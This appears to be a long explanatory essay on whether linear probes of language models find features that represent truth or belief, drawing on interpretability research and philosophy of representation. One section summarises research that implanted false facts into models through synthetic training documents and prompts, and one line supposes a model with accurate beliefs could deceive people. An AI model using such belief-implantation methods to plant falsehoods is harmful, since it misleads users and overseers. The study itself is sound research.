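Makelov and colleagues described this patching illusion in 2023, and a published reply contested their argument. It can be hard to say which pathways are dormant, since one that is idle for city statements may be active for other text. The risk also depends on how researchers choose the direction. If they search for the direction that changes the output most, they may well find one that includes a dormant part. The difference-in-means direction in this example is (2, 0), which has no dormant part, and adding it would correctly have no effect.

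A full swap is a good control. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged, which exposes the illusion. The team should also check that the changed activations resemble ones the model produces for real statements. In this example they don't, because no ordinary statement has a second number of 1.

### Effects on more than True/False answers

An effect that passes these checks may still appear only when the prompt asks whether a statement is true. True/False answers and their reworded versions are enough to show that the model uses the feature when asked to judge statements. To claim that the model uses it more generally, the team also needs to test prompts that don't ask for a judgement, because a mark of truth should affect what the model does there too. It might affect whether the model corrects a statement or relies on it to work something out.

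Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model shows how much registering truth could help with predicting text. Its sequences name a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that recognises which kind of sequence it is reading reduces its average loss on the second attribute by

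H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The entropy of whether a sequence is true is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The trained model became more confident about the second attribute when the first was correct. This suggests an experiment on a large model, in which researchers move its representation of one statement towards false. If the model uses truth in the same way, it should become less confident about the next fact.

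It is less clear how much a model gains from this when it trains on real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that annotators had marked about 2% of the events mentioned in a set of news articles as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels apply to events, not statements, so a true report that a bomb failed to explode might be counted as false. The result is therefore weak evidence that false statements cluster together.

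*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to go beyond True/False answers and change the content of what a model writes. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that move information separately. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of some heads along truth-related directions while the model wrote its answers. This made the model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

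A question such as "What happens if you swallow a watermelon seed?" is neither true nor false. Adding a truth direction while the model answers it may therefore make the model write in a more careful or factual style, without marking any statement as true. Marks and Tegmark also contrast their work with this study because they tested their directions on different data from the data used to find them.

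Yang and Jia provide the best evidence of a wider effect. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers that the models should have been able to recognise as wrong. For example, a model answered Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately where she was born, it named somewhere other than New York City. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would retract it. Llama3.1-8B retracted only 26% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind.

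Researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from right and wrong answers to other question sets and applied it only at the last token of the new answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made three models take back more than 70% of all answers, while steering towards "correct" reduced this to nearly zero. One reason was that steering towards "incorrect" made the models keep writing after they answered. Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers without steering, but after only 0.2% when steered towards "incorrect".

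The direction did more than change the next word. When Yang and Jia added "is" after each answer, so that the model had to continue the sentence, steering raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted from 57% to 97%. The share of its retractions that were justified fell from 83% to 50%. About half of the answers were right, so the model was now retracting nearly all of those too. This would be a serious fault in a method for improving accuracy, but it is the expected result in a test of whether the model uses the direction, because the researchers had moved the right answers towards "incorrect" as well.

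Much of the effect passed through attention. Yang and Jia copied the information that attention heads pass on from the answer's last token in a steered run into an unsteered run. The model then took back 98% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions. When they changed only how strongly the most affected heads attended to the answer, it took back 59%, hardly more than with no change. Steering therefore seems to have altered the information about the answer that reached later tokens. They also steered Llama at mistakes partway through mathematical solutions, and it went on to reach the right result in 20% of these cases. Some of this may come from trying again, so a fair comparison would make the model retry without telling it that anything was wrong.

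On these questions, Yang and Jia's probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and much better at predicting which answers the model would take back, which complicates calling this a truth feature. Similarly, the uncle acts on his own forecasts even though they are wrong. The city team therefore has to use the same feature and the same kind of statement to test both whether the feature tracks truth and whether the model uses it, rather than combine results from separate studies.

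Effects on factual answers have been smaller. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions that worked for only one kind of data raised the log of the ratio of right to wrong by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. Steering with the general truth direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones that the model uses. The general direction also contained information about flattering the user, and steering with the direction for flattery alone lowered the ratio even more.

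The improvements were larger when the model already favoured the right answer, and they came from making the wrong answer less likely. That looks more like strengthening a preference than marking a statement as true. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and say steering did not reliably change which answer the model preferred.

Two other results are more encouraging but provide less evidence about outputs. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a premise towards "false", the scores of conclusions it contradicted rose. They measured those scores along the same direction they had used to shift the premise, so the result concerns how the model processes the premise, not what it then writes. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports that steering along probe directions reliably changes later behaviour.

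There is good evidence that truth-like features can affect True/False answers, and reasonable evidence that a related feature affects whether models take back what they have said. There is still little evidence that models rely on such features when they use facts for other purposes.

### The city feature under intervention

Suppose the city team computes a difference-in-means direction from its plain and negated statements. The direction classifies new statements almost as well as the logistic probe and passes the earlier checks too. The team changes activations at the full stop and measures four outputs. For the fourth, the team adds "Visitors to Lagos pay in" after statements such as "The city of Lagos is in Peru." and counts how often the model names the Peruvian currency.

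| Change and output | No change | Truth direction | Europe direction, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements towards true: P(True) − P(False) | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.74 |
| False statements towards true: "Yes" to "Is this statement false?" | 90% | 24% | 88% |
| True statements towards false: the model adds a correction | 3% | 31% | 4% |
| False statements towards true: the model names the stated country's currency | 22% | 25% | 23% |

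Adding the truth direction to true statements leaves their gap at about +0.8, so damage from the intervention is an unlikely explanation. The second row rules out a simple preference for the word "True". A full swap of activations also changes the answers, as expected if the model normally uses this information. But with 200 statements, the change in the last row could be due to chance.

The team found a feature that tracks truth in statements about real cities, and it can claim that this feature also affects whether the model calls those statements true and whether the model corrects them. The team has no good evidence that the model uses the feature when inferring other facts from a city's location.

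## Deciding whether the feature represents truth

The city team's feature gives a high score to the statement that Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, is in Niger. The team would like to say that the model is wrong about Tiztoutine because the feature represents a false statement as true. To justify this claim about the feature's content, the team needs a reason to judge the feature by where the town is rather than by, for example, what the training text said about it.

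### Information, use and possible error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition, and turns each into a test.

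A probe that works on new inputs is enough for the condition on information, so the city feature meets it. The test for use is stricter than the team's interventions so far. It calls for a change a to the activation h that makes every plausible probe g less certain about the property:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the entropy of the probe's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. The change must also leave probes for other properties almost unaffected, and the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to "is" as the next verb and 1% to "are". If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the prediction worse, but it wouldn't show that the singular/plural information had been removed. For the city feature, "True" and "False"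 should become equally likely, while the model should still be able to output the country Lagos is in.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding looks at the model's failures. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, the team can lower the score for Tiztoutine and see whether the model now answers "False".

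A feature that controls True/False answers will nearly always pass this test, whatever it represents. Suppose the city feature really marks common belief, and most people place Bratislava in Slovenia. A high score for "The city of Bratislava is in Slovenia." would then correctly mark a common belief, but lowering it would still improve the model's answer, because the team grades answers against an atlas. The high score counts as an error about truth only because the team chose a task that is graded on truth. Harding acknowledges that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and she stipulates the task to set aside the question of how a model's states come to be about the world.

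*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account should avoid this relativity, and drops the condition on misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That is fair, since a wrong mark on Tiztoutine explains a wrong answer only together with an account of how later layers use the mark. But a researcher who claims that a feature represents truth can hardly leave out the possibility of error, because the claim would then mean little more than that the feature varies with truth.

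### When the probe is wrong and when the model is

Suppose the team's probe mislabels 10 of 200 plain test statements. These are errors by the probe, because the team built it to predict whether statements are true, but they may not be errors by the model.

The team can ask the model about the ten cities in several ways and refit the probe on different samples of the training statements. For four cities, the model answers correctly but the refitted probes give different results, so the probe's decision boundary is probably in the wrong place. For the other six, the model gives the same wrong answer each time, the refitted probes all give the same result, and changing the feature corrects the answer, so these look like mistakes by the model.

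Even then, the feature may accurately track something other than truth. A thermometer next to a radiator gives the wrong temperature for the room, but it may correctly measure the air around it. Similarly, the training text might support all six statements. To call them the model's mistakes, the team needs an account of what determines the feature's content.

### Content from information

In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed that representation depends on information. As Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain, he held that a state carries the information that p only if, given suitable background conditions,

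P(p | the state) = 1

Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the circumstances, there is never smoke without fire. By this standard, a feature that is right 96% of the time doesn't carry the information that a statement is true. Other philosophers require only that smoke make fire more probable. The city feature meets this weaker condition, since a high score raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.5 to about 0.96.

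However, the weaker condition is too easy to meet. In the set where common opinion matches the atlas on 960 of 1,000 statements, even if a feature followed truth perfectly, a high-scoring statement would be 96% likely to be commonly believed. The feature would carry information about both truth and common belief, and the definition doesn't determine which one the feature represents.

The strict condition has a different problem. If a state can carry the information that p only when p is true, it can never be mistaken. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, and can misrepresent it later. For a language model, the natural learning period is training on text. During that training, the feature's link to the world ran through the text, some of which was wrong. If the feature came to match anything perfectly, it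 more likely matched what the text generally supported than what was true.

Dretske answered a similar problem about vision by pointing out that people see a coin as round from many angles, although the image on the retina keeps changing. The visual state therefore carries information about the coin without carrying information about any one image. The city feature likewise responds to both plain and negated statements, so it doesn't mark a particular sentence. But it could still be marking all these sentences according to what the training text supports overall, so Dretske's reply doesn't show that the feature carries information about the city itself.

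Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of all the main theories of representation, including Dretske's. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that a model can represent something it never received directly. It doesn't help decide whether the city feature represents truth, because text about cities can be wrong, whereas an accurate list of Othello moves determines the position on the board and so cannot misdescribe it.

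### Changing the text while the world stays the same

Robert Nozick, also in 1981, used counterfactual conditions to say when a true belief is knowledge. Adapted to a feature, they are:

if p were false, the feature would not be high for p

if p were true, the feature would be high for p

The statement "The city of Paris is in France" can't show whether the feature follows the world or the text, because the two would change together. If Paris were not in France, books and websites would place it elsewhere, and a model trained on them would give the statement a low score. The feature therefore appears to meet both conditions, whichever of the two it follows. Researchers can test which it is by changing the text a model is given while the facts stay the same.

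Suppose the city team writes thousands of articles that place 50 real cities in the wrong country, such as Lyon in Belgium, and trains a copy of the model on them. The team trains another copy on articles that place the cities in the correct country, to measure the effect of extra training by itself. The table gives invented mean scores over the 50 cities.

| Model | Statement naming the real country | Statement naming the planted country |
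|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Trained on accurate articles | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Trained on false articles | 0.22 | 0.81 |

Lyon is in France throughout, so only the text can explain the change.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a real version of this experiment. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were obviously false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and some were subtly false, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The rest were invented events dated before or after the model's training data ends. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the fact in the prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly.

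They then trained logistic probes on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, and tested them on questions about the implanted facts. They counted a result as a success only if the probe labelled the implanted answer true and the original answer false. Training on documents did well by this standard for most kinds of fact, and failed mainly on obvious falsehoods. In most cases, the probes therefore agreed with the training documents, even though the implanted claims were false.

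Facts stated in the prompt also scored well on this test. But when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it often abandoned those facts, while it mostly kept facts from the documents. Something as shallow as a persuasive prompt can therefore produce a high score on a truth probe.

A harder test gave more varied results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 claims to separate what was actually true from what was false, and tested each one on the claim left out. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

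Slocum and colleagues note that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and that the probes partly responded to how normal a statement seemed. We therefore can't conclude that the model still marked the other falsehoods as false. A direction learned from the other subjects failed to separate the plausible falsehoods from truths, but another direction might separate them.

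The experiment shows that the feature depends on the world only through text. It doesn't show whether, after training on false articles, the feature misrepresents where Lyon is or correctly represents what the text says. A person who learned geography from a forged atlas would also come to think that Lyon is in Belgium, and that false belief would still be about Lyon. Nozick's conditions don't settle the question, because they are meant to distinguish knowledge from other true beliefs, and false beliefs have content too. They also concern situations close to the actual one, and a world full of fake articles about Lyon may be too remote to count.

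### How text alone can produce the feature

A third approach is to ask why the feature exists. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a truth-like feature arises in their toy model and what it does. Each subject in their data has one attribute that follows it far more often than any other, and this attribute counts as the true one. Statements in the data appear with others of the same truth value.

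The main version had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of its sequences were true. Training had two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the attribute for each subject, and predicted it with a probability near 1 even after a false statement. A linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute when the previous statement was false. The feature took longer to appear when fewer sequences were false, and did not appear when none were.

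A simpler version, in which every word has its own direction, shows how the feature works. Attention combines one contribution from the subject x and another from the attribute y:

from the subject: −α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x))

from the attribute: α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

Here g(x) is the attribute memorised for x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject memorised for y. The e terms are directions for subjects, the u terms are directions for predicted attributes, and the coefficients are positive. If y is the attribute memorised for x, then g(x) = y and g⁻¹(y) = x, so the terms tend to cancel.

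Suppose all four coefficients are 1. The sum is then zero for a true statement. For a false one, it has four parts of length 1 at right angles, so its squared length is 4. Suppose the activation also has a separate constant part of length 1. The activation's total length is then 1 for a true statement and √5 for a false one. The model next divides the activation by its length, a standard step called normalisation. The constant part stays at 1 for a true statement but shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, and a linear probe can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones before the division. Normalisation also makes predictions sharper after a true statement, which is how the feature affects the output.

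They trained small transformers, with up to nine layers, on English sentences paired in this way and found the same sequence of memorising first and separating later. They then looked for signs of it in models trained on ordinary text. The probability that LLaMA3-8B gave to the right answer in a sentence about which language someone speaks was lower by a factor of about 4.5 when two false sentences came before it instead of two true ones. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. The added vector was three times the difference between the true and false averages, which is large enough to push activations well outside their usual range.

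The table follows Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. Memory is the share of sentences the model completed correctly. The probe predicted whether the sentences before the last one were true or false.

| Training step | Memory | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

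The two phases overlap, since the probe improved while the model was still memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. In Pythia, the separation built up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation created it.

### What training selected the feature to do

Ruth Millikan's 1984 account ties content to function. In one of her examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. The slap means danger because taking cover serves its purpose only if there is danger. It would still mean danger even if beavers gave many false alarms, because a signal's content depends on the condition under which the response to the signal does what natural selection preserved it for.

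Nicholas Shea has a related account, in which internal states represent the world by standing in relations to it that a system can exploit to perform a task. Natural selection and learning can both stabilise such a task. The relation that fixes a state's content helps explain how the system succeeds. The account extends naturally to language models, because training keeps whatever improves their performance.

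The toy model's task is to predict the next word, and the feature helps because it registers whether the attribute in the text matches the memorised one. If the researchers had called the frequent attributes false and the rare ones true, training would have gone exactly as before, but the same feature would mark falsehood. So the feature's function is to mark agreement with stored associations. A follower of Millikan might also consider how later computation uses the feature. It raises or lowers the model's confidence about the next statement, which helps only if the text is correspondingly reliable or unreliable. On that view, the feature might mean "this text is reliable".

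One can defend the truth reading for large models by pointing out that most texts place Paris in France because Paris is there, and that writers can check. If a stored association predicts what new writers will say because they all describe the same world, then truth is part of the explanation of why the feature helps. This defense is weaker where most writers share a mistake. A feature that marked a common error as true would help the model predict text, so on the truth reading, training would have rewarded a failure. Agreement with text explains the feature's usefulness in both cases, which makes it the better candidate for the function that the feature acquires when the model learns to predict text.

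Later training may change this. Harding points out that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it is unclear which task should determine what a feature represents. She cites Mollo and Millière's suggestion that the later stages encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world. If people check a model's answers against an atlas and reward the correct ones, a feature that supports correct answers survives because it matches where the cities actually are. If they reward answers that merely sound right, it survives because it matches their opinions. The city team could compare copies of the model from before and after this training. If a feature began to affect answers only after training that rewarded correct ones, there would be a stronger case that it represents truth.

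### Four candidates for the content

The table compares what a high feature score for a statement p might mean. "Training text" is what the model learned from, and "context" is the text before the statement.

| Content | Status of a high score for a planted falsehood | Evidence in its favour | Assumption it also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is true | Mistaken | High scores for truths the model had to work out | Content depends on a task in which truth matters |
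| p is what the training text says | Correct | Scores that follow the text even where the model could work out the truth | Content depends on learning to predict text |
| p fits this context | Correct only if the context supports it | Scores that follow whatever the prompt says | Content depends on the cues in the prompt |
| p is to be asserted | Correct if the model should say it | Scores that reverse when the model should answer wrongly | Content depends on what the feature leads the model to say |

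The last candidate fits the evidence poorly if "to be asserted" means "about to be said", because the city probe stayed mostly correct even when the model was told to answer wrongly. But the phrase could also mean that p is suitable to say under normal conditions. The feature's effects fit this reading well. The feature changed whether the model called a statement true or corrected it, but it hardly changed which currency the model named, whereas a mark of truth should also be useful in drawing inferences.

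Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, defends a similar view of whole models. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers construct, and do not represent the world directly. He uses "represent" as philosophers of science do when they discuss scientific models, so a feature inside a language model could have different content from the model as a whole.

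The feature cannot represent only agreement with the context, because the city's real location also moved the scores in the test with the story about Paris. Models also do not treat all contexts alike. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, with each document following a prompt that stated the fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag, translated the model's middle-layer activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken".

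Before this training, a false fact in the tag produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. Afterwards, it produced no more than a true fact did. The original model seldom asserted the false facts, so Sutradhar and Roger measured its reactions to sentences written by the trained model, but they found much the same when they measured reactions to the prompt alone. Counting words is cruder than using a truth probe. Still, the result suggests that training can determine whether a model treats a prompt as a source of facts or as a claim to doubt, a difference that the content "p fits this context" leaves out.

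The feature could still represent either truth or agreement with the training text. No score on a planted falsehood can decide between them, because a high score would be an error if the feature represents truth but correct if it represents agreement with the text. Statements that the model has to work out, such as which of two obscure towns is further north, are more informative. If the feature marked these correctly, it could represent agreement with the text only if that included agreement with everything that follows from the text, which for many statements is close to truth. The city team has no such evidence yet, because its probe failed on sums. Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple equations did transfer to cities, but equations as short as "37 + 15 = 52" probably appear in the training text.

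There may be no further fact that settles whether the feature represents truth. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether its visual signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". The signal helps the frog catch food whichever interpretation is right. A researcher can accept the same indeterminacy about a model, as long as the paper doesn't then count the feature's scores on planted facts as errors.

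### Whether the minimal reading helps

If saying that p is true adds nothing to saying that p, a feature could mark the model's acceptance of p without representing the concept of truth. For example, the rest of the activation could represent that Lyon is in Belgium, while the feature shows that the model accepts this and isn't merely processing the sentence. The vertical stroke in Gottlob Frege's 1879 logical notation had a similar purpose. It showed that the writer was asserting what followed, without adding to the content of the assertion.

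A model can be wrong without having the word "true" or the concept of truth. If it accepts that Lyon is in Belgium, it is mistaken simply because Lyon is not in Belgium.

Describing the feature in terms of acceptance rather than truth is arguably more than a change of wording, because acceptance, like good evidence, differs from truth under negation. A model with no information about a town can rightly accept neither "The town is in Niger" nor its negation, although one of them is true. Deflationists can agree, since their schema makes only "p is true" equivalent to p, and nobody holds that "the model accepts that p" is equivalent to p. Models have no information about many statements, so this difference is a reason to prefer the description in terms of acceptance.

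A more serious objection is that a concept of truth lets someone reason about statements whose content they don't know, which a mark of acceptance on particular statements would not. Someone who hears that exactly one of Anna's two statements is true, and then learns that the first is false, can conclude that the second is true before knowing what it says. Language models can follow such reasoning in words, so they may well have something like the concept, but the feature may not be connected to it. To test this, the team could write a prompt in which Anna says that Lagos is in Peru, raise the feature's score for that statement, and ask the model whether everything Anna said is true. If the answer changed, the feature would at least affect how the model uses the word "true".

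The last objection concerns the word "represents". Information, counterfactual dependence and function are substantial relations between a model and its surroundings. Using one of them to explain why a feature represents that Lyon is in Belgium may seem to bring back the substantive theory of truth that deflationists reject, because a representation is true if it represents that p, for some p, and p. Millikan herself defends a correspondence theory. But a deflationist can reply that only "represents that p" needs a substantive explanation, not the final "and p". This reply seems right, and it answers Dummett's worry as long as the account of content doesn't itself rely on truth. The minimal reading then removes the need for a theory of truth, but the team still needs a theory of what makes the feature about Lyon's location and not about articles on Lyon.

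### What the city team can say about content

The team's feature meets the condition on information. It also meets much of the condition on use when the model judges and corrects statements. Its scores followed the planted articles, as they would if the model had learned a falsehood. The team now has to choose an assumption and state it.

A probing paper might assume that the feature's function is to help the model answer correctly, because the last stage of training rewarded answers that people had checked. The paper can then claim that the feature marks statements about the locations of real cities as ones the model accepts, and that the mark is mistaken when the city is not in the country named. Without that assumption, the strongest claim it can make is that the feature marks these statements either as true or as agreeing with what the model has learned from text.

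## Deciding whether the model believes, knows or lies

If training rewarded correct answers, the city team can say that its feature marks certain statements as ones the model accepts. Belief involves more than this, though readers will probably take the claim to mean that the model believes those statements. Someone who believes that Lyon is in France also rejects the claim that it is in Belgium, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and relies on the belief when booking a train.

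### Four criteria for belief

Economists and decision theorists often measure people's beliefs by offering rewards. In one scheme, a forecaster who announces a probability x for an event receives

1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens, and 1 − x² dollars if it does not

Researchers can measure a person's beliefs by paying for forecasts under a rule where honesty earns the most on average. Under one such rule, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for announcing 70% but only 75 cents for announcing 90%. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number a model computes, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the model's activations and propose four criteria for recognising them.

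The first is accuracy. The marks should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it performs well. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought people interpret an unknown language in a similar way. They first assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only then can they identify the speaker's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence. They rejected this for models trained on ordinary text, because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. But they allow that it may suit models trained on specially written data, such as the copy of the city model that learned from fake articles. That copy's mark on "Lyon is in Belgium" is inaccurate, but reasonable given what it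 read.

The second criterion, coherence, has two parts. The marks should be consistent with each other, and they should cover combinations of statements as well as single ones. If a and b are the probabilities of two statements, the probability that both are true has to satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose the city team's probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.95 and "Lagos is in Nigeria" 0.90. The two statements joined by "and" should then score between 0.85 and 0.90. A statement should also keep its score when reworded, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Without this consistency, it would be hard to say what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the answer. For example, the scores for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky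 Way is odd" should add up to 1. But many properties other than truth are coherent too, which is why CCS could find the wrong feature.

Uniformity means that one method of reading a model's representation of truth works on every subject. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes the representation useful to researchers, who could use it to find out what a model believes about questions they cannot answer themselves. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Herrmann and Levinstein add that uniformity depends on the available methods. If a theory correctly predicted that a model evaluates "A and B" at a later layer than "A", a method that followed the theory could be uniform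 even though it read different layers.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is fruitful to treat a particular representation as belief, and the answer can depend on researchers' tools. Poor uniformity, where a model represents truth differently in different domains, is a reason not to call one feature "the model's beliefs". It is a much weaker reason to deny that the model has any beliefs. If people's brains stored beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic in completely different ways, nobody would conclude that people lack one or the other.

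The last criterion is use, which requires the model to rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. In one example, a model recommends an umbrella when asked what to carry in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend a newspaper instead. Such predictions are harder for belief than for grammar, because what an agent does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Having more true beliefs would also help a model deceive people, if that were its goal.

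A representation can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and even people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent. The better a representation satisfies the criteria, the more useful it is to treat it as belief-like.

### Tests of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard applied the four criteria to several language models, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Accuracy was high in large models, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate in all the models. Probes on single attention heads gave the most encouraging results.

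A moderate coherence score could come from conflicts among the model's marks or from errors in the probe. Suppose a model marks a statement and its negation consistently, but the probe's reading of each is typically off by 0.1 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, the sum of the scores will typically differ from 1 by about 0.14. Mendozza and Søgaard used probes calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of statements scored 0.8 are true. Calibration corrects the scores on average but leaves errors on individual statements. To tell whether the model or the probe is responsible, researchers could fit several probes to different samples of statements. Conflicts that appear with every probe are more likely to come from the model.

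The result for uniformity is weaker than it sounds, because a probe trained on several subjects together may combine unrelated features, as in the earlier example of cities and chemistry.

### How well a belief survives alongside others

Two beliefs can seem equally strong and still differ in how well they fit with everything else a model accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is more fragile. They measure the stability γ of a believed statement P as

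γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x is any statement other than P that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest score of any statement that counts as believed. If P's score stays above t given 880 out of 1,000 such statements, its stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues got these numbers using the three-way probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had developed. Statements classified as true counted as beliefs, those classified as false as disbeliefs, and the rest as suspended judgement. For the conditional probabilities, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P." and trained another probe on those. They tested 12 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Stability was highest for cities, where the typical model averaged 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. Belief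 strength alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

They also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with nearly equal scores but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then had a user challenge the answer three times. The model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, with medians between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 24 combinations the confidence interval included zero, and in one the effect clearly went the other way. So stability seems to be related to a model's behaviour, but too weakly to predict how it will respond about any particular city.

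Part of the measured instability comes from the method. Dies and colleagues use a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. Suppose P scores 0.60, the threshold is 0.58, and x is unrelated to P but has a 10% chance of being false. If the scores were perfectly coherent, "Given x, P" would score 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. That is below the threshold, so x would count as undermining P, even though an unrelated x would not change an ordinary conditional probability. Dies and colleagues chose this scoring to keep all scores on one scale. When they used a second method that excludes cases where the conditional is neither true nor false, most stability scores moved close to 1, though the two methods ranked the statements in broadly similar ways. They therefore advise against comparing absolute scores across methods.

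At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, meaning that they satisfied all the conditions that the three-valued logic imposes. The violations were usually small. To become coherent, typical scores would have to change by only about 1.5 percentage points for cities and 5 to 6 points for the other subjects.

Dies and colleagues warn against reading a probe's outputs as the model's credences (its degrees of belief). They describe the outputs as estimates of how well a model's representations support a statement, and doubt that there is a single hidden set of credences to observe. One reason for caution is that a calibrated probe's score can differ from the model's credence. If a model were completely certain of 100 statements, 96 of them true, a calibrated probe that couldn't distinguish between them would give each a score of 0.96. That score is the proportion of such statements that are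 true, while the model's credence in each would be 1.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede object that current probing methods cannot rule out that language models only accept claims, without believing them. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, a driver who must not miss a flight may plan as if the motorway will be blocked, without believing that it will be. Acceptances affect what an agent does, occur on every subject and have to fit together reasonably well, so a representation of what a model accepts could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

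A belief changes with evidence and otherwise stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance can change with the practical stakes. The driver may stop assuming that the motorway is blocked once there is no flight to catch, even without new information about traffic. Friedman and Duede suggest varying both the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system continues to treat as true.

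The city team could do this with small towns that the model is unsure about. Before each test statement, the team would provide a page from an atlas or a novel that places the town either in the country the statement names or somewhere else. It would also tell the model that it needs the location to send either a postcard or an ambulance. Every statement would begin "In reality," to prevent the ambiguity in the earlier test with a novel. The table gives invented mean scores.

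| Text before the statement | Sending a postcard | Sending an ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas places the town in the country named | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Atlas places the town elsewhere | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Novel places the town in the country named | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Novel places the town elsewhere | 0.41 | 0.40 |

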